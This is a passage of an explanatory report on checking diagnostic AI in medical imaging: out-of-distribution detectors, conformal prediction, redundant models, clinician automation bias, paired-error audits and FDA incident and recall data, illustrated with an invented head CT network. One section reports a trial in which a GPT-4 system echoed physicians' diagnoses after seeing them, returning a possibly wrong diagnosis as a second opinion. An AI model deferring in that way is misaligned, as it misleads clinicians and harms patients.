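D = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of numbers for the new scan, μ is their average over the training scans, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. If each scan had only one number, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a scan with a value of 16 would have a distance of (16 − 10)² / 4 = 9. The check rejects scans whose distance exceeds a set limit.

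Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, built a different check for a model that outlines lung tumours on CT. They wanted to catch scans of the wrong body part that the hospital's image system had misrouted, as well as other chest diseases that can look like tumours. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a third approach and tests it on MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The results below are AUCs:

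| Check | Similar but unfamiliar images | Very different images |
|---|---|---|
| Lung CT (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan) | Above 0.93 (lung clots; chest scans without COVID-19) | Above 0.99 (kidney cancer; healthy pancreas) |
| Brain MRI, a weaker method called RMDS (Gutbrod and colleagues) | 0.59 (stroke), 0.57 (tumours) | Above 0.99 (heart; abdomen) |
| Brain MRI, the best method, MDSEns (Gutbrod and colleagues) | 0.98 (stroke), above 0.99 (tumours) | 1.00 (heart; abdomen) |
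| MedMNIST (*Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging*) | 0.90 on average | 1.00 |

All four checks did better on the very different images. In the lung and brain tests, they were better at catching a wrong body part than an unfamiliar disease in the right one. The MedMNIST test compared whole collections of images, so it didn't test this difference. RMDS detected hearts and abdomens almost perfectly but was barely better than guessing on strokes and brain tumours, so a hospital that tested it only on misrouted scans would greatly overestimate how well it catches unfamiliar diseases.

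Part of MDSEns's apparent success comes from recognising unfamiliar equipment. In a test on microscope slides, its AUC was 0.99 when the type of tumour, the species, the scanner and the laboratory all differed from the training data. The AUC fell to about 0.72 when only the type of tumour differed and the slides came from the same scanner and laboratory. Hospitals normally scan patients with rare diseases on their usual scanner, so the AUC for an unfamiliar bleed in the invented network is likely to be closer to 0.72.

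The pattern also has exceptions. On the surgical videos, three of the four best methods did worse on cataract operations and bowel polyps than on other kinds of abdominal surgery. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods, and those that did well on everyday photographs often did poorly on medical images. A hospital should therefore look for results on its own type of scan.

A check can have a high AUC and still perform poorly. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) instead sets the limit so that the check accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it catches. It reports that this count and the AUC can give sharply different results. The MedMNIST method had an AUC of 0.90 on similar images, but when it classified 95% of one group correctly (familiar or unfamiliar), it misclassified 29% of the other.

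Even a check that accepts 95% of familiar scans produces many false alarms. Suppose 200 of the invented network's 100,000 scans are unfamiliar in some dangerous way, and the check catches 60% of them. It would correctly reject 120 scans, but it would also reject 4,990 familiar ones. Only about one rejection in 43 would be correct, so staff would soon learn to override the check.

Some published tests are too easy to be informative. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in telling 50 brain MRI scans from 50 other images, including photographs and X-rays. The check's only error was flagging an MRI scan, so it caught all 50 of the other images. But hospital scanners don't produce photographs, and the paper lists brain CT and damaged MRI images as harder tests still to be done. Even for these easier images, catching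 50 out of 50 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 6%.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan train their check on examples of what it should reject, using as few as 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar scans. This suits foreseeable problems such as a child's scan or the wrong series. The check also worked fairly well on two groups it hadn't seen, patients with COVID-19 and patients with breast cancer, with AUCs above 0.94. But it examines the regions that the model has outlined as tumours, and the model nearly always outlines something, even on unfamiliar scans. The head CT tool correctly finds nothing on most scans, so the method might not transfer to it.

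None of these checks would stop the tool from missing a tiny bleed on an otherwise ordinary scan, because nothing about the scan is unfamiliar.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version that splits the data in two. They write about predicting a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, but the same steps work for a diagnosis:

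1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on 999 other scans for which the right answer is known. These are the calibration scans.
3. Give each calibration scan an error score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
4. Sort the scores and take the one at position 0.95 × (999 + 1), which is the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
5. For a new scan, list every answer whose error score would be 0.70 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

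If the model gives a new scan a 10% probability of a bleed, the prediction set contains only "no bleed". At 40%, the set contains both "bleed" and "no bleed", and a radiologist should treat the scan as undecided.

The guarantee requires the new scan to be exchangeable with the calibration scans, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change the probabilities. The new scan's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 950 lowest. However bad the model is, the coverage, or share of sets that include the right answer, is still at least 95% on average, but a poor model produces more sets that contain both answers.

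That average can be nearly worthless for a rare condition. Only 5% of the invented network's scans show a bleed, so a program that always answered "no bleed" would have 95% coverage and miss all 5,000 bleeds. The network can fix this by calibrating on bleeds alone, which guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future bleeds will get an answer that rules out bleeding. The tool already misses 5% of bleeds, so conformal prediction hasn't made it better at finding them, though it has given the threshold a statistical guarantee.

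A group within the bleeds can still get no protection at all. If the coverage is 0% for the 2% of bleeds in the posterior fossa and 96.94% for the others, the average is:

0.02 × 0% + 0.98 × 96.94% = 95.0%

Barber and colleagues give a similar example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for no patient under 25.

### Can every subgroup have a guarantee?

Ideally, each patient would get 95% coverage given their own age, symptoms and scan. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that no method can usefully guarantee this without assumptions about the data. A finite number of calibration cases can't rule out a small group of patients for whom the model is always wrong, so a method with this guarantee would have to give infinitely wide predictions on average. Similarly, a tool with two possible answers would have to return "bleed or no bleed"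 almost every time.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help. They required coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of patients. An easy but wasteful way to achieve this is to aim for overall coverage of 1 − αδ. With α = 5% and δ = 2%, that means 99.9%. The method then makes errors on at most 0.1% of patients. Even if all those errors fell within one subgroup containing 2% of patients, that subgroup's error rate would be at most 0.1% / 2% = 5%.

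Their main theorem says that no method can do essentially better. If a method keeps the promise for every possible distribution of the data, then for continuous data its predictions have an average width of at least:

the smallest value, over c from 0 to 1, of (1 − α) / (1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

L(p) is the smallest average width that could give overall coverage p if somebody knew the true distribution. At c = 1 the expression is L(1 − αδ), the width needed for 99.9% coverage in the example. Smaller values of c account for methods that randomly give some patients no answer.

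The theorem shows that a manufacturer can't promise equal protection to every subgroup without either making assumptions or giving answers too vague to use. It doesn't show that any particular tool fails a subgroup. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several related impossibility results and later attempts to get beyond average coverage.

One reply is to choose the subgroups in advance and calibrate each separately. This gives a real guarantee, but each group needs enough cases. With fewer than 19, the position in step 4 falls beyond the end of the list, and the only safe set contains every answer. Stricter promises need more cases:

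| Coverage promised to the group | Fewest calibration cases | Time to collect 100 posterior fossa bleeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 10 weeks |
| 99% | 99 | 1 year |
| 99.9% | 999 | 10 years |

These are bare minimums, because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as patients. A hospital has only one. With 19 cases, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 0.9^19, or about 14%. With 999 cases and a 95% target, the true coverage would almost always be between 93% and 97%.

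Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, such as all patients who resemble a given patient. This works if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data, but the theorem's lower limit applies again if the collection is too complex. Someone also still has to specify the groups. Oakden-Rayner didn't think of Paget's disease until she saw the hip fracture model's errors, so she wouldn't have included it.

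Conformal risk control, another reply, limits an average loss instead of the share of wrong answers. The team could count a missed posterior fossa bleed as a loss of 1 and a small, stable bleed as 0.1. It then lowers the threshold until:

(n × average loss + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration bleeds and α is now the highest acceptable average loss. If every miss counts as 1, a limit of 1% needs at least 99 bleeds with no misses, and 999 bleeds would allow nine misses. A limit of 0.1% needs 999 bleeds with no misses, compared with 2,995 in the zero-failure test for the same rate. Risk control needs fewer bleeds, but its guarantee is weaker. The zero-failure test gives 95% confidence about one particular tool, while risk control keeps the loss below the limit only on average. Weighting the losses helps with severe bleeds that the team has labelled, but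 a small group can still have a much higher loss than average.

Both replies also depend on exchangeability, so a new scanner can invalidate them overnight, and the hospital would have to monitor for such changes.

### A second model

A second model can check the first one's work. If the invented network runs two models and flags a scan when either finds a bleed, a bleed goes unflagged only when both miss it. Suppose each model misses 5% of bleeds and has a specificity of 90%. If their errors were independent, the two would miss 12 or 13 bleeds a year, compared with 250 for one model alone.

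Two models are rarely that independent. They may have been trained on the same public scans, with the same few epidural bleeds and the same radiologists' labels, and faint bleeds will be hard for both to detect. In the experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program, the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. If the second model misses 40% of the bleeds that the first misses, 100 bleeds a year still go unflagged.

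The pair would also raise up to 18,050 false alarms a year if the two models' false alarms are independent. That is almost the same result as lowering the first model's threshold, which left 100 bleeds unflagged and raised 19,000 false alarms. If the models shared 40% of their false alarms too, the total would be 15,200, and adding the second model would have a modest advantage over lowering the threshold. A hospital should make this comparison before it pays for another licence.

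Checks built on the same model can be completely redundant. Gutbrod and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the Alzheimer's model's confidence, and all three had the same AUC, to two decimal places of a percentage, on each of the seven sets of unfamiliar scans. With only two possible diagnoses, all three measures rank scans by the gap between the model's scores for the two, so a hospital that used all three would be no better protected than if it used one.

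There is some evidence that combining models helps on average. In the benchmark of questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, teams of general language models did better than single models. But a better average doesn't show whether the models in a team still make the same worst errors.

A second model is likely to add more if it does a different job from the first. For example, a language model could compare the radiologist's finished report with the tool's output. This would catch a correct alert that the radiologist dismissed, because the tool would have flagged a bleed that the report doesn't mention. It would also catch a network fault that kept an alert off the list, because the report would describe a bleed with no matching alert. It wouldn't catch a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed, because the report and the output would agree.

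The invented network can measure how much two image models' misses overlap before it relies on them. Radiologists catch 240 of the first model's misses each year, and the network could run the second model on those stored scans. If the second model misses 96 of them, the overlap is 40%, with a plausible range of about 34% to 46%. This test would leave out the ten bleeds that the radiologists also missed, which may well be harder to detect. To look for those, the network could run the second model on scans that radiologists reported as normal and have someone reread the ones it flags.

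## Clinician review as a safeguard

Most plans for diagnostic AI rely on a clinician to catch its errors. In the invented head CT network, if radiologists miss their usual 4%, 10 of the tool's 250 missed bleeds go unreported each year. But suppose radiologists feel reassured when the tool doesn't flag a scan, read it less carefully, and miss 20% of these bleeds. Then 50 go unreported, and the network has five deaths or permanent disabilities a year instead of one. Separate accuracy tests of the tool and of unaided radiologists would give the same results in both cases.

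A radiologist might relax when reading unflagged scans because so few of them show a bleed. With a specificity of 90%, the tool flags 14,250 scans a year and leaves 85,750 unflagged, of which 250 show a bleed. That is 1 in 343, compared with 1 in 20 among all scans, so a radiologist who reads 40 unflagged scans in a shift will come across a bleed about once in nine shifts.

The tool could still help patients overall. Unaided radiologists miss 200 of the 5,000 bleeds. If a flag cuts their miss rate on the 4,750 flagged bleeds from 4% to 1%, they miss about 48 of those, plus 50 that the tool didn't flag, which is about half as many in total. But 40 of those 50 patients would have had a correct report without the tool. A study that measured only average accuracy would show a large improvement without showing that the tool led to those 40 misses.

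A hospital that found 50 double misses couldn't tell from the number alone why they happened. Radiologists may have deferred to the tool, or the tool may miss the same faint bleeds that radiologists would have missed anyway, and these two problems have different remedies.

### Cases that are hard for both

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 theory of separately written programs starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's version fails on a particular input. If two teams work separately, both versions fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is:

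average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent across all inputs, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only when every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written versions should fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never speak to each other. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions, published a year later, found that they did.

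Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, apply these results to clinicians and language models. A clinician and a model may find different cases hard, so the variance in the formula becomes a covariance. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both, and negative if each does well where the other does badly. The invented network might look like this, with radiologists working unaided:

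| Bleeds (invented) | Number a year | Tool misses | Radiologist misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to see | 500 | 160 (32%) | 110 (22%) | 35 |
| Easy to see | 4,500 | 90 (2%) | 90 (2%) | 2 |
| All | 5,000 | 250 (5%) | 200 (4%) | 37 |

Within each row, the two readers' errors are independent. The overall miss rates are still 5% and 4%, but double misses rise from 10 to 37, even though the clinician never defers to the tool.

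Studies of real scans suggest that people and software share some difficulties but not all. Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues ran a commercial bleed detector on 4,946 head scans from a Berlin trauma centre and 17 other hospitals (*Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, 2021). Doctors had already reported the scans, so the software couldn't have influenced their reports. The doctors and the software both identified 205 bleeds, the doctors alone identified another 33, and the software alone identified 29.

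The software missed three epidural bleeds that the reports included, and it found none that the reports had missed. Subarachnoid bleeds accounted for 13 of the misses on each side. Of the 29 bleeds missing from the reports, 25 were on scans taken at night, in the evening or at weekends. This may reflect tiredness or thin staffing, which don't affect software, but hospitals also do many emergency scans at those hours.

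The study can't show how many bleeds both missed, because a neuroradiologist reviewed only the scans on which the software and the report disagreed. The fish-counting method from the antibiotic study gives a rough figure:

33 × 29 / 205 ≈ 5

This estimate assumes independent errors, so the true number is probably higher if the same bleeds are hard for both to detect. To find the missed bleeds, someone would have to reread the 4,579 scans that both had called clear.

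*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested older detection software on mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal, from women who were later found to have cancer. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers classed as plain misses, but only 5 of the 20 they classed as showing only minimal signs. Software like this is therefore much better at catching lapses of attention than subtle disease.

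Results for chest X-rays are more encouraging. In *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, radiologists missed 8 of 65 nodules or masses, and the AI detected 7 of those 8. With so few cases, its true detection rate for nodules that radiologists miss could be as low as about 50%. Amoei and colleagues also cite Zöller and colleagues, who found that on 2,133 written cases, language models' errors were more like each other's than like physicians'. That is some reason to prefer a clinician to a second model as a check, provided the clinician works independently.

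### Deferring to a wrong result

An experiment by Alberdi and colleagues gives a rough measure of both causes. One group read mammograms with detection software and another read them without it. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the unaided readers missed it in 54% of readings, compared with 79% for the readers with software. The unaided readers' miss rate shows that these cancers were hard for people too. The 25-point difference is probably due to deference to the software, unless one group was more skilled than the other.

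The experiment in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem of unequal groups by testing the same radiologists with and without AI. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, on four occasions at least a month apart. Each time, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that they believed came from AI programs but that the researchers had chosen. For four of the patients with cancer, the supposed AI result was "normal".

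The analysis excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story. The other five missed those four cancers an estimated 2.7% of the time without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with the wrong result, depending on how the researchers presented it. The supposed AI also called eight healthy patients abnormal, and the rate of unnecessary follow-up for them rose from 51.4% to more than 80%.

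The rise in misses is about as large as the jump from 4% to 20% in the head CT example, but it is based on 20 readings in each session. The plausible range for the miss rate is 0.4% to 16.0% without AI and 21.5% to 46.9% in the worst condition. The absence of a flag from a triage tool may also have a weaker effect than the word "normal", which appeared on the image and which the experimenter read aloud. But half of the X-rays in the trial showed cancer, and radiologists who read hundreds of clear scans for every missed bleed may be less alert than those in the trial.

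Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
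|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because the baseline is helpful suggestions rather than none. Choosing the wrong category also isn't always as serious as missing a cancer. But when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

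*Black Box Warning* cites a study from clinical practice in which automated heart tracings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. These errors were false alarms, so the study is weaker evidence about missed diagnoses.

### Wrong advice from a language model

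In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI training protects doctors from automation bias. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

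Blinded reviewers gave physicians with sound advice an average score of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice these average differences.

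However, both groups had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the flawed advice was than none. Some of the difference may come from help that only the first group got. All the physicians in the trial were trained, so training may have reduced the effect, but it didn't remove it. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a training course as proof that its doctors will catch the model's errors.

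Deference may be less common outside experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers checked whether physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments by trying to tell the notes of physicians who had its help from the notes of those who didn't. They did barely better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weak evidence about rare errors, because a few physicians could have accepted a few dangerous statements without noticeably changing the notes overall.

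### Ignoring good advice

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In a randomised trial, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American physicians to write management plans for cases from their NOHARM benchmark. Each physician handled six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the resulting 606 plans by the same method as the AI systems' answers.

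Physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but many plans left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. Physicians who used the model exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's. This suggests that physicians and the model tend to omit different things, which is encouraging for a system in which each checks the other.

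The trial doesn't contradict Qazi's, because nobody planted errors in GPT-5.4's advice. Following all of the advice would have worked well in these cases but badly in the three flawed cases in Pakistan. A physician who follows 70% of all advice, regardless of whether it is right, rejects 30% of the good advice and accepts 70% of the errors. Physicians are a safeguard only if they are more likely to reject advice when it is wrong, and average scores with and without AI don't measure that.

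According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study in which an AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on chest X-rays, as measured by AUC. Radiologists who were given the model's output did not improve on average, because they gave it too little weight. He proposed letting AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's output only when they are unsure. This could work well on average, but it removes the human check on the AI's confident errors, and models can be very confident about images unlike any they were trained on.

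### Who answers first

Clinicians might defer less to an AI if they form their own opinion before seeing its analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis at the start, and others after recording their own answers.

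Doctors scored an average of 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for the answers they recorded before seeing the AI's. The three-point difference could easily be chance, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9% better. When doctors answered first, their scores on those decisions rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

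Taken alone, these results slightly favour showing the AI's answer first. But the AI averaged 87% on these cases, so following it was usually wise. The trial wasn't designed to test what happens when the AI is wrong, and the order that produces the best average score might also produce the most errors shared by the clinician and the AI.

In the trial, the AI also deferred to doctors. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a doctor had listed. It did in 3% of cases when the AI answered first and in 48% when it answered after seeing the doctor's list. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes instructions telling the system to analyse the case before considering the physician's input, but these evidently weren't enough to prevent the deference. A doctor who pastes a wrong diagnosis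 into such a system may get it back as a second opinion and become more confident in it.

The software can easily solve this problem by sending the model only the facts of the case, storing its answer, and revealing it after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. The doctor and the model then can't influence each other's first answers.

### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how far errors overlap before it adopts a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information, then score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Their worked example is invented, like the head CT network, and covers 1,000 cases:

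| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. Both are wrong in 15 cases, or 1.5%, 2.1 times as many. The 95% interval for the 1.5% runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which is above 0.71%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

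The second column shows how well the clinicians would work as a safeguard. They were also wrong on 15 of the 75 cases the model got wrong, or 20%, which is about twice their overall error rate. Deference can't explain this overlap, because they never saw the model's answers. The correlation between the two sets of errors is only 0.10, so a hospital that looked only at the correlation might think the overlap was negligible.

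Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the rate of joint errors is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, which makes the limit 0.86% in this example. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital has to examine more cases or restrict the tool's use. This test requires a very large audit. Even if the errors were independent, the pair would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. By the same method, an 80% chance of passing would take roughly 31,000 cases, each with a confirmed diagnosis.

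Choosing a tool by the ratio can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a clinician and a model are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 4% of cases, but they pass because the ratio is 1. The pair in the worked example fails, although both are wrong in only 1.5% of cases. Amoei and colleagues guard against this by separately requiring the model to be accurate enough, and they want a stricter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm. A hospital should also limit the joint error rate, since that determines how many patients get a wrong answer from both.

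Testing for rare errors requires an impractical number of cases. If errors in the head CT network were independent, 0.2% of bleeds would be missed by both readers. The network would need about 71,000 bleeds, or 14 years of scans, to have a 60% chance of passing the test.

The network could learn much more from fewer scans by starting with the 250 bleeds that the tool misses in a year. Radiologists could read these scans, mixed with others, without seeing the tool's output. If they missed 10 of the bleeds, their true miss rate on such bleeds would probably be between 2% and 7%. If they missed 37, it would probably be between 11% and 20%, which would be clear evidence that the same bleeds are hard for both the tool and radiologists. The 250 must include bleeds that the original report also missed. The network would have to find these through follow-up scans or by having a panel reread scans.

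The network would then repeat the test with the tool's output visible, using other radiologists or waiting long enough for the first group to forget the scans. Any increase in the miss rate would be due to radiologists deferring to the tool. About 70 bleeds read each way would usually be enough to distinguish a 4% miss rate from a 20% one.

Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a four-way count for its own clinicians and a fixed language model. Their audit also begins by measuring clinicians and the model only separately, so they too recommend repeating it with clinicians using the model.

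### Keeping the clinician's judgement independent

If radiologists in the invented network miss 20% of the bleeds the tool doesn't flag, 50 bleeds a year are missed by both. Having radiologists record their own judgement before seeing the tool's result could prevent 13 to 40 of these double misses. It would prevent 40 if radiologists would have missed only 4% of the unflagged bleeds without the tool, and 13 if 37 of the 50 would be missed anyway because they are hard for both the tool and radiologists to detect. Catching those faint bleeds would take something else, such as a second reading by a specialist or a repeat scan a few hours later.

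It is also hard to have radiologists record their own judgement first when they use a triage tool. A flagged scan moves up the list, so its position reveals the tool's output before the radiologist opens it. The hospital could hide the flags and mix some unflagged scans in with the flagged ones, though flagged patients would wait slightly longer. Radiologists would then have less reason to assume that a scan is probably clear.

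Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. In the invented network, the tool would flag 190 bleeds a year that the radiologist misses, along with 9,500 healthy scans that the radiologist correctly calls clear. A second radiologist would have to read all 9,690 scans, or 51 for each missed bleed. This might be worth the extra reading, but it wouldn't find any of the 10 to 50 bleeds that both the tool and the first radiologist miss.

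Warning physicians about doubtful advice from a language model may help them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

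That is a worthwhile gain from a cheap measure, although the trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so the warnings had many errors to catch. If only one in a hundred were wrong, most warnings might be false and physicians might learn to ignore them. And if all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician would see a green light next to a dangerous recommendation.

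Bernstein and colleagues found that the way AI results are presented matters in imaging too. When the supposed AI wrongly labelled cancers normal, radiologists missed 33.0% of them if it gave only labels, and 20.7% if it also drew boxes around suspicious areas on the X-rays it called abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort, which left more attention for the other images. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Telling radiologists that the hospital wouldn't keep the AI's result slightly reduced unnecessary follow-up and may have reduced misses. But a hospital that deleted the results would lose records it needs to investigate failures.

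None of these measures works if the clinician has no time to use it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that overseers need to be able to recognise an error and act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. In one of their examples, an AI tool detects bleeding on head CT scans. A radiologist reads each scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance. Time is set aside for reviewing the AI's output.

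The invented network's risk estimate shouldn't assume that its radiologists miss only 4% of unflagged bleeds until the network has measured the rate. The trials of wrong AI results make 20% a reasonable figure to plan for, which raises P1 from 1 in 10,000 scans to 1 in 2,000.

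## Finding failures after the system is in use

Once the invented network relies on its head CT tool, it can compare its risk estimates with what happens to patients. Many hospitals would start with incident reports. These reports describe how devices have failed, but they are a poor guide to how often a diagnostic tool misses disease, because people can report only the misses they notice.

### What incident reports contain

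Manufacturers that sell medical devices in the United States must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions that may involve their products. Doctors and patients can send reports too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

One analysis covered 266 reports on devices that use machine learning, submitted between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with data input contributed to 82% of the events, but most of these problems were mechanical, such as an X-ray arm that moved unexpectedly or a scan that stopped halfway. A mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports. Only 15 reports described faulty data, such as cut-off images, and 25 described errors by an algorithm. The 82% figure is therefore of little use to a hospital that buys software to read scans from its existing scanners.

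Mistakes in how people used the devices accounted for only 18 events, but 10 of those harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 events that began with the device. In five reports, people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor detects irregular heartbeats, not heart attacks, so the result may well have been correct. At least one user delayed going to hospital because of the result. An emergency doctor makes the same mistake by assuming that nothing is wrong with a patient because the system raised no flag.

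*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Most were about either a laboratory machine that identifies microbes or a home blood glucose meter. The field for where the event happened was empty or uninformative in all 943. Two reports were in the "death" category, but neither linked the death to the device.

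It is also hard to establish a cause from such reports. The TruDi Navigation System, which is not a diagnostic tool, shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. According to Reuters, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the system gained AI in 2021, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The later reports allege at least ten injuries, including two strokes. Both stroke patients have sued, and Reuters could not verify their allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The reports can't establish whether the AI made the system more dangerous, partly because the second period was longer and surgeons may have used the system in many more operations.

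### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and linked 60 of them to 182 recall events. Of these events, 43% came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault could count several times.

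Lee and colleagues describe that 43% as about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. This comparison is about how early recalls happen, not how many devices are recalled. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found recalls for 5.8% of AI devices, which it describes as lower than the rate for other devices. AI devices may therefore be recalled less often but sooner.

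A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a still lower count, with recalls for 43 of 903 devices, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The rate was 12% for products that combined software with hardware and 2% for stand-alone software such as the head CT tool. Stand-alone software may be safer, but its failures may also be harder to notice than a broken machine. Manufacturers can correct software with updates that they don't label as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count.

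Recalls were more common among devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than among devices with one (2.6%). Companies that run clinical studies may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that testing prevented recalls, but a hospital could reasonably ask for such a study before buying a device. Hospitals can't count on public warnings to reveal every problem. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched.

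### Why reports give no failure rate

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the database's reports to calculate event rates or compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the devices caused the reported events, and the FDA doesn't know how often people use each device.

Suppose two bleed detectors each have ten reported misses:

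| Invented | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported misses | 10 | 10 |
| Share of misses that staff report | 50% | 1% |
| Actual misses | 20 | 1,000 |
| Scans | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
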